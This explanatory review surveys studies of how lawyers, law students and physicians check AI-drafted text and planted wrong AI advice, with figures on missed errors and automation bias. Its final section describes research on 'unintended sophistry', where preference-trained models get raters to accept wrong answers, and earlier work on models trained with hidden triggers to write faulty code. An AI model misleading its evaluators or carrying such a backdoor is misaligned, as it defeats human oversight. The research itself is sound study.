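Schwarcz believes the students accepted the worse passages from Gemini rather than writing them themselves. He thinks Gemini made small wording changes that left the text vaguer or more repetitive, and that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred to it. He called this speculation and said the researchers have much less evidence for it than for the result on comprehension. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas presents the same explanation as a finding. Comparing each student's draft with Gemini's suggestions and the final memo would show where the worse passages came from.

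If Schwarcz is right, these false acceptances were unusual because the students didn't need to search a database or know any more law to reject a bad edit. They had written the better version themselves less than two hours earlier and had it in front of them. Schwarcz suspects that their familiarity with the memo made bad edits harder to notice, because writers rereading their own work know what they meant and miss wording that no longer expresses it.

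Tired students might have made good memos worse even without Gemini. Everyone used Gemini in the last task, so there was no group revising by hand to test this. Some of the pattern could also come from the grading. A very high score often reflects both a good memo and a lucky grading, so it tends to fall when the memo is graded again. Very low scores tend to rise for the same reason. This would produce some of the split between strong and weak memos even if the revisions changed nothing, though how much depends on how consistent the graders were.

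The trial with Vincent and o1-preview had no such split, and Schwarcz says that AI helped the strong students there too. He attributes the difference to the task, since polishing a finished argument in a hurry gives the AI many chances to damage it and few to improve it. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that he advises limiting AI use when tired or close to a deadline.

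### Warnings

Nearly every chatbot carries a notice that it can make mistakes, and courts and bar associations have also issued many warnings. A warning can make people more skeptical without leading them to check the output, and those who do check can still miss the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance.

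Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University study of whether warnings make students check ChatGPT's output. The researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both kinds of task under a time limit meant to imitate a real deadline. Those who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check the summaries. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the mathematical answers.

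Some students said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and some said they had run out of time to check. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, told the magazine that students hadn't exactly ignored the message, but that competing pressures and trust had overridden it. The effort of checking may also have mattered. A student can check a summary by looking for the claim in the source, but checking a hard calculation can mean redoing it.

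The article gives no sample size or checking rates, so readers can't tell whether the warning about summaries changed the behavior of many students or only a few. A significant result on one task and a nonsignificant result on the other don't prove that the warnings worked differently, because the two effects could be close in size but fall on either side of the significance threshold. Students who check a summary may also still miss its errors.

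Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave high school seniors math puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not reduce this reliance.

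Skepticism about AI may do little by itself to keep people from being misled. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which a total of 1,223 people read a misleading article written by AI. Warning them in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's claims reduced that influence, but only the warning and correction together eliminated it.

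The more specific message helped more, at least in that study, and the Boston result on summaries points the same way. A lawyer who is warned that AI invents cases still doesn't know which citations in a particular brief are invented. However, a specific correction requires someone else to find the error first.

### Students in place of lawyers

Schwarcz considers his students good proxies for lawyers in their first or second year of practice, and law firms give real work to students over the summer. He is much less sure that the students are good proxies for experienced lawyers. He would like to test experienced lawyers too, but thinks he would need at least about 100, and paying each for three hours would cost more than he has been able to raise.

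Some of the differences probably make students miss more errors than lawyers would. The students had little experience, the subject was unfamiliar to them, and no client stood to lose a case. Schwarcz predicts that senior lawyers would get more out of AI, because judging other people's drafts is a large part of their job. That seems plausible for a senior lawyer who reads the draft closely. In the Chicago lead-paint case, however, the lead lawyer was experienced but signed a motion without checking all of its citations.

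Other differences work in the opposite direction. In the second trial, the students had all their sources in a packet, instructions to read them, and three hours with nothing else to do. They knew someone would grade their work. A lawyer in a busy practice may have none of these advantages, and many of the lawyers in the court record never looked up the cases they cited.

The missing penalty probably matters less than it might seem. The researchers in the second trial paid students for good performance. In a separate experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania, also described in Scientific American, paying people for correct answers made them defer less to a faulty AI, but they still sometimes deferred to it. Much larger stakes don't always prevent mistakes either, as shown by the lawyers who filed further invented cases after a warning.

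The two trials are therefore better evidence about people told to check than about people left to decide whether to. Neither trial tested whether lawyers would approve a draft with planted false citations.

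## Physicians approving AI-drafted messages to patients

Researchers have tested physicians this way. US patients often write to their doctors through a patient portal, a website or app linked to their medical record. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, and a clinician is supposed to read it, then send it, edit it or write a new one.

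### Four errors in 18 drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors.

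The table lists each error and the correction it needed. The range of 13 to 15 comes from a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, and the figure for the last error comes from Medical Economics.

| Planted error | What a correct edit had to do | Physicians who failed to fix it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in a medication name | Restore the right name | 13–15 |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Replace it with current guidance | 13–15 |
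| No response to urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Tell the patient to get urgent care | 13–15 |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug | Send the child to an emergency department | 15 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening buildup of acids in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. It often causes vomiting, so it can be mistaken for a stomach virus.

The average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 fixed all four. If 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis and 13 missed each of the other three errors, the total is 54 misses out of 80, or 67.5%. This is already slightly above the reported average, so the number who missed each of the other errors was probably 13 or very close to it.

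Two of the errors were in the draft's wording. The other two were omissions, which should be harder to notice. For example, general advice about stomach viruses can be accurate, and the physician has to see from the parent's message that it is wrong for this child. Yet the physicians let the typo in a drug's name through about as often as the possible blood clot. They knew enough medicine to correct the name, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why they let it through. Some may have seen the typo and thought it harmless.

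Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. Since 13 to 15 failed to fix each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in, so they had read at least part of it. The physicians who made no edits are harder to classify, because reading a draft closely and finding nothing to change leaves the same record as sending it unread.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 80% said they reduced mental workload, and 75% considered them safe to use, although all but one physician had just sent a patient a message containing at least one error. While 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, only 70% agreed that they were accurate, so at least four physicians trusted the drafts without agreeing that they were accurate.

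The sample is too small to estimate rates precisely. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the rate among physicians in general could plausibly be from about 41% to 85%. Four errors are also too few to establish which kinds physicians miss most often.

### How close this comes to signing a brief

A physician in this simulation was in much the same position as Peter LoDuca with the *Mata* filing. Each was professionally responsible for a fluent text written by someone or something else. Approving the text took a moment, but checking it properly would have used up some of the time the draft had saved. The physicians also had a queue of similar drafts, most of which were fine.

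The physicians' check was easier in one respect. The signs of ketoacidosis were in the message they were answering, so they didn't have to search a database.

If a physician misses an error in an AI-drafted message, nobody who reads it later is likely to catch it. Unlike a lawyer reading an opponent's court filing, a parent who reads that a child has a stomach bug has no reason to look for mistakes, and may not know which symptoms should cause alarm.

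TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* describes interviews with 40 patients, nearly all of whom insisted that a clinician review any AI draft. The researchers recommended software that prevents clinicians from sending a draft they haven't reviewed. Such software might stop some unread drafts, but it would not have helped the physicians who edited a draft and still missed the error.

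### Reviewing drafts without planted errors

Biro and colleagues had no group answering the same messages without AI, so the physicians might have made some of these mistakes unaided. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, includes that comparison. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The group answered every question three ways: from scratch, by editing a GPT-4o draft, and by telling the AI system what to change. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them. They rated answers written from scratch as harmful 14 times and edited drafts seven times.

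The drafts' advantage may come partly from their length. Surgeons who wrote from scratch averaged about 90 characters per answer, compared with 335 for edited drafts, and a very short answer can leave out something the patient needs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a physician without AI would have sent a better answer.

The surgeons could edit 144 of the drafts directly, and they left 110 of those unchanged. They spent an average of 27.9 seconds per draft overall and 50.2 seconds on each one they edited, which works out to about 21 seconds for each draft they left unchanged. That is enough time to read a draft of roughly 60 words, but not to look much up.

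The physicians did catch some plain falsehoods. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, and both surgeons who worked on it removed the claim. But one surgeon, who would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". A simple count of misses would record this as an oversight, even though he had noticed the problem.

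Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested review on a harder task. Their AI system, g-AMIE, interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. It then drafted a medical note and a message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps. Twenty experienced primary care physicians reviewed these drafts and others by human clinicians, without knowing who wrote each one. The researchers told the physicians to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

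The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of them, and usually objected that the reviewer had not edited the note properly. The edits improved the diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. There was often little to improve, since g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was usually right.

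The reviewers also did poorly with drafts written by human clinicians. The independent physicians approved of an even smaller share of decisions on these drafts, 40% for one group of clinicians and 28.3% for the other. The reviewers didn't know whether a machine had written the text, so misplaced trust in a machine is an unlikely explanation.

### Real inboxes

Clinicians at work can ignore a draft, and they usually do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these pilots, they sent only 2.6% of the drafts with no or minimal edits. In another trial, physicians tended to keep the draft's pleasantries and rewrite the substance.

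The simulation's miss rate doesn't translate directly into harm, because unused drafts don't reach patients. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 7% of the GPT-4 drafts in one study would have been unsafe if left unedited. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include 70 unsafe ones. Clinicians who used every draft and missed two-thirds of the problems would send about 47 of them. With the same miss rate, they would send about nine if they used only 20% of drafts and used safe and unsafe drafts at the same rate.

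Those figures are only illustrative. Clinicians probably discard bad drafts more often than good ones, and newer models should make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did. But clinicians would also be tempted to use more of them if the drafts were better. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty, about three times the share in the GPT-4 study, and people may be less alert when errors are rarer.

There is little direct evidence from working clinics on whether clinicians catch errors in AI drafts. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI systems that write medical notes have mostly measured time and workload instead. So did a study of AI-drafted replies at Columbia University's medical center, described in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. Clinicians replied 29.5% faster when they used the drafts, but overall response times rose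 8.6% after the center introduced the tool, partly because reviewing drafts takes effort.

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey on clinical documentation, clinicians reported verifying an average of 70% of what AI had drafted for them. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, while those who had come across errors checked more. Some may have sensibly concentrated on the riskiest passages, but the survey could not distinguish this from carelessness.

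### Cardiologists working with AMIE

A trial with cardiologists had a much better outcome. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 real patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists, from a pool of nine, assessed each case. One of them, chosen at random, had help from AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google closely related to g-AMIE. This cardiologist could read AMIE's assessment of the patient and ask it questions. A subspecialist in inherited heart disease then judged both cardiologists' assessments without knowing which one was made with AMIE's help.

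The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

The cardiologists also reported clinically significant hallucinations by AMIE in seven of the 107 cases (6.5%). In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, then corrected itself when the cardiologist asked about it. Asking the same tool to check its own output is risky, as it was in *Mata*. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most hallucinations.

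The 6.5% figure can't support that conclusion, because it counts only the hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. If AMIE's output included a made-up finding and the cardiologist believed it, the study recorded the case as having no hallucination.

The number of significant hallucinations reported also depended heavily on which cardiologist was reading. Percentages in the supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* suggest that one cardiologist reported three of the seven in 10 cases. Another reported none in 14 cases, and said that AMIE had saved more than half the usual time in 13 of them. The first cardiologist's cases may, by chance, have contained more hallucinations. But if all nine cardiologists had reported them at that rate, the total would have been about 32.

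The subspecialists' ratings are better evidence that the cardiologists caught errors. *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024) found that an earlier version of AMIE, working alone, made more clinically significant errors than general cardiologists did. If that was still true of the version in the trial, cardiologists who copied its assessments would have done worse than their unassisted colleagues. The assisted cardiologists did better, so they must have rejected some of AMIE's errors. However, this inference combines results from two versions of AMIE, and the newer one may make fewer errors.

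Some errors still reached the final assessments. One assisted cardiologist mentioned a drug for obstructed blood flow out of the heart when the patient had no obstruction, and another got the patient's age wrong. The subspecialists' comments don't show whether these mistakes came from AMIE or the cardiologist.

Reviewers can miss errors even in their own field of expertise. Leon, of Stanford, tested language models on cardiac surgery tasks and found that the most common human failure was accepting a flawed answer on first review.

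### Why the cardiologists did better

Specialist knowledge probably explains less of the difference than it seems to. The cardiologists worked on cases they would normally refer to someone more specialized, while recognizing a possible blood clot is ordinary work for a primary care physician.

The studies differed more in their tasks. Biro's physicians started with a finished message, so if they sent it unedited, the error went to the patient. The cardiologists had to complete their own assessment, with AMIE's version as a reference. They could copy from it, but they had to decide what to write about the diagnosis, further tests and treatment. They could also check an invented finding against the patient's test reports and original images.

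The trial's questionnaire may have made the cardiologists more careful too. After each assisted case, they reported on it whether AMIE had hallucinated or missed anything, so they expected the question from the second case onward. Physicians answering messages in an ordinary inbox get no such reminder. Time may also have mattered, since a complex heart case invites longer thought than a portal message, but the trial relied on the cardiologists' own estimates of time saved.

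The two studies also measured different things. Biro and colleagues counted how many known errors reviewers missed, while O'Sullivan and colleagues compared the final work with what cardiologists produced without AI. Reviewers can do badly on the first measure and well on the second. Suppose that cardiologists without AI make significant errors in 24 of 100 cases. AMIE's reminders about tests and treatments prevent errors in 15 of those cases, but AMIE also introduces errors into six other cases, and the cardiologists miss four of them. The final work has errors in 13 cases, close to the trial's result, even though the cardiologists miss 67% of the errors AMIE introduced, about the same share as the physicians with the simulated inbox missed.

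## Physicians and lay participants given wrong AI answers

Nobody knew how many errors AMIE had made in the cardiology trial, so nobody could calculate what share the cardiologists missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the wrong advice themselves and choosing at random who receives it.

### Physicians trained to use ChatGPT

From June 20 to August 15, 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and colleagues ran the trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were registered physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

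Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical resources and a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for practicing doctors.

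Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given clean advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7).

Physicians scored 18.3 points lower on their leading diagnosis when given flawed advice. A clinically reasonable alternative earned half credit, according to the registry entry on MedPath, so the drop in score is not quite the same as the drop in how often they were right.

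Both differences understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they average over six cases, only three of which had wrong recommendations. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. For the physicians who consulted ChatGPT, the drop would be nearer 40 points. These figures are rough because a physician who caught one error might have rejected good advice on the next case, and some of the loss would then have come from cases with correct advice.

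### The missing group without AI

The two groups had the same training, cases and time limit, so the planted errors very likely caused the difference. But the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, so the difference includes the benefit of right advice as well as any harm from wrong advice. Suppose physicians diagnose half of the cases correctly when working alone and 90% with right advice. If they all ignored wrong advice, they would still diagnose half correctly. The two groups would then differ by 40 percentage points even though the wrong advice had misled nobody.

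The difference in accuracy between people given correct advice and people given flawed advice is the sum of two effects. One is how much correct advice raises accuracy compared with working alone, and the other is how much flawed advice lowers it. A trial without an unaided group measures only the sum.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same group, did include physicians without AI. Its 58 participants had also taken 20 hours of training, LUMS reported. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Taken at face value, even the physicians given flawed advice in the later trial did far better than the physicians without AI in the earlier one.

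However, the two trials' scores are probably not on the same scale. Physicians with clean GPT-4o advice in the later trial scored 13.5 points higher than physicians using GPT-4o in the earlier one, so the trials must also have differed in their cases, advice, physicians or grading.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured participants' accuracy when an AI gave them right answers, when it gave them wrong answers, and when they had no AI. They used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

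In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could ask it as many questions as they liked or ignore it.

Participants opened the chat for slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong and 92.7% of the time if it was right.

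Counting all problems, including those for which nobody opened the chat, participants solved 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. People without AI solved 45.8%. Right answers therefore raised the rate by 25.2 points and wrong answers lowered it by 14.3, which together make up the 39.5-point gap. In this experiment, comparing only right and wrong advice, without the group that had no AI, would have made the harm look nearly three times as large as it was. The split could well be different for physicians.

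People with access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time solved around 51% of the problems, slightly more than people without it. If they behaved the same way with a less accurate chatbot, access would start to lower their accuracy only once it was wrong about 64% of the time. Following the chatbot was reasonable for anyone who couldn't tell which answers were wrong, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

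The chatbot raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it, but they were only about 5 points more accurate. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and it was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Doubt about an answer would therefore be little help in deciding which ones to check.

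### Deference and inability

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In the pooled data, they count it whenever a participant consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, which happened in 73.2% of consultations where the chatbot was wrong.

This count overstates deference because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people often give anyway. Participants working alone in the first experiment got 54.2% of the problems wrong. Someone who thought "10 cents" and then got the same answer from the chatbot had not given up a better answer.

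Random assignment allows a rough estimate of how many correct answers were lost because the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all problems, but participants had opened the chat for only 52.8% of them. If the wrong answers affected only people who opened the chat, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points when it was opened. So in 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, participants gave its answer in about 80, but the wrong answers reduced the number of correct responses by only about 27.

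Those 27 are still a lot, and trust in AI seems to be part of the reason. Participants in the first experiment who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow them, probably in part because they could see the mistake.

In the narrower sense, automation bias means following a machine despite having contrary information. To show this, researchers need to know what people would have concluded without the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that made this comparison possible. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses during every consultation, but physicians could see them in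 only about half, chosen at random.

When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched one of its suggestions 55.8% of the time if the suggestions were visible and 38.8% of the time if they were hidden. About 70% of what looks like deference may therefore have been physicians making the same mistake as the assistant because the same symptoms misled them. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of the effect of seeing the suggestions, although it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

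An eye-tracking study described by Sánchez gives stronger evidence that AI can make people miss things they would otherwise find. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error when their automated aid gave no alert. However, the test set contained unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary screening.

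The effect of wrong advice also may not depend on whether physicians think it came from AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, yet their diagnoses were not significantly different. Physicians' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how they use its advice.

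Gaube and colleagues call physicians susceptible if they misdiagnosed both of the cases with wrong advice. By this definition, 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the physicians in internal and emergency medicine were susceptible. But nobody read the X-rays without advice, so many of the "susceptible" radiologists may have erred because the X-rays were hard. A physician who would misdiagnose half of such cases unaided would misdiagnose both about a quarter of the time.

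### Experience and training

If inability explains many of the errors, more experienced people should make fewer of them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists received suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

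Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The higher figures include the help of correct suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged not measuring how well the radiologists read without AI.

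Experience made a clear difference only when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups scored within three points of each other, so a hospital that measured its readers' accuracy while its AI system was working well would not learn which readers could catch the system's mistakes. The experienced radiologists may have been more skeptical, or just better at reading mammograms.

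*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, also found that more advanced residents were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The residents in the study judged written descriptions instead of images.

All 44 physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Sánchez points out that the course may still have helped. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, and they might have done even worse.

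Such a course may do more to help people use good advice. Trained physicians in the group's earlier trial in Pakistan gained 27.5 points from GPT-4o after adjustment. Sánchez also reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues that did not test training, in which 50 physicians gained only 2 points from GPT-4, a difference that chance could explain. But physicians without AI scored 74% in Goh's trial and 42.6% in Pakistan, so those in Pakistan had far more room to improve. GPT-4o alone outscored the trained physicians who had access to it by 11.5 points, so they may have rejected some correct advice or never asked for it.

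### Pay, feedback and time pressure

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people check more carefully when correct answers earn them money. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned right after each problem whether they had solved it. The other 212 got no bonus or feedback.

Participants with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%). This suggests they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more suspicious of the chatbot in general.

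The table compares accuracy in the first and third experiments. The last two columns use the group or problem without AI as the baseline.

| Experiment | Solved without AI | Solved, AI right | Solved, AI wrong | Gain from right answers | Loss from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 25.2 points | 14.3 points |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 points | 11.7 points |
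| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 points | 18.7 points |

Pay and feedback raised accuracy everywhere, including on the one problem that each participant worked on without the chatbot. Wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 18.7 points from that higher baseline, compared with 11.7 points without pay and feedback. People who could solve more problems alone had more correct answers to lose. The increase could be chance, since the baseline uses only one problem per person, but there is no sign that the loss shrank.

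Participants received the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback may well have mattered more, because people found out within seconds that the chatbot's answer had misled them. Few professionals learn of their mistakes so quickly. A lawyer may hear about a false citation from an opponent weeks later, and a physician who sends a patient a faulty message may never learn of the error.

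Lawyers who filed invented cases often blamed a lack of time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants who had only 30 seconds for each problem followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as those with no limit (72.3% of the time compared with 74.6%). The time limit made a bigger difference when participants rejected a wrong answer. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2% of consultations, but rejected it and still failed in 13.8%. Some of them may have failed because they ran out of time, since the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong.

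### Warning lights and explanations

A warning about a particular answer, unlike the general warnings that students received, could direct a busy person's attention to the cases that need it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

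One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

That average covers all six cases, so it does not show the signal's separate effects on correct and flawed advice. If the signal changed nothing on the three cases with correct advice, it raised scores by about 15 points on the three with flawed advice. If it led physicians to reject some correct advice, the gain on the flawed cases must have been larger. The benchmark figure may also have contributed, since the same physicians received both it and the signal.

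The average also doesn't show what physicians do when the light is wrong. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could be worse than no light, because it gives the physician a reason to stop looking.

The trial probably made such cases rarer than they would be in a clinic. The other models had to detect mistakes that the researchers had inserted. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, the case may be hard for language models in general, and the other three are then more likely to agree with it. A fair test would use ChatGPT's own errors and count how often the light turned green on them.

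In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) left GPT-4's own errors in place and tested explanations instead of warnings. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The other two formats showed no statistically clear improvement.

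When the AI listed alternative diagnoses and both its top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. They gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% when it came alone. Doctors use lists of alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but here the list seemed to encourage it.

However, the three formats were not wrong about the same cases. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it produced a list and in four when it wrote out its reasoning. In some of the extra cases, radiologists might have chosen the same wrong diagnosis even without the AI. Spitzer and colleagues counted every match as following the AI. Separating deference from shared mistakes would require checking how often the radiologists without AI gave the same wrong diagnoses.

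## Raters judging answers before and after preference training

The trials with wrong advice tested how people respond to errors they are shown. Wen and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when developers train a model on human approval. In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, they compared language models before and after this training. The share of wrong answers that people accepted was 18 to 24 percentage points higher after training. Other researchers have since examined the code and argue that flaws in the setup probably caused much of the effect.

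### Three scores for the same answer

Wen and colleagues name three scores in preference training. The oracle reward is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not. The human reward is 1 if a person with limited time accepts the output and 0 if not. The training reward is the automatic score that training raises. In unintended sophistry, the training and human rewards rise but the oracle reward does not.

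Earlier researchers had mostly made misleading models on purpose. Some told a model to deceive its readers, some trained it to write faulty code whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt, and some used rewards designed to be abused. Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry. They described their own setup as a standard one that did not encourage the model to mislead, and the later dispute is largely about whether that description is right.

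### Stories and programs

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers kept two of each question's four answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of problems that the model had to solve by writing Python programs.

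Both models were small, with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) each. The reading model was Meta's Llama 2, and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder. The researchers first trained the reading model to imitate 531 answers with arguments and the programming model to imitate 2,148 correct programs, which produced the "before" versions. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the training reward, which produced the "after" versions.

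The study used two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how their evaluators checked code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule predicted the evaluators' later verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) better than actual correctness did (0.49), and nearly as well as one evaluator's verdict predicted another's (0.63).

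The programming model therefore trained on a rule that imitates how hurried students test code, rather than on anyone's ratings. This differs somewhat from preference training as developers usually practice it.

### The evaluators and their pay

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, but after a practice round they dropped those who were inaccurate or careless, agreed with the model blindly, or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts as their own. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than typical paid raters.

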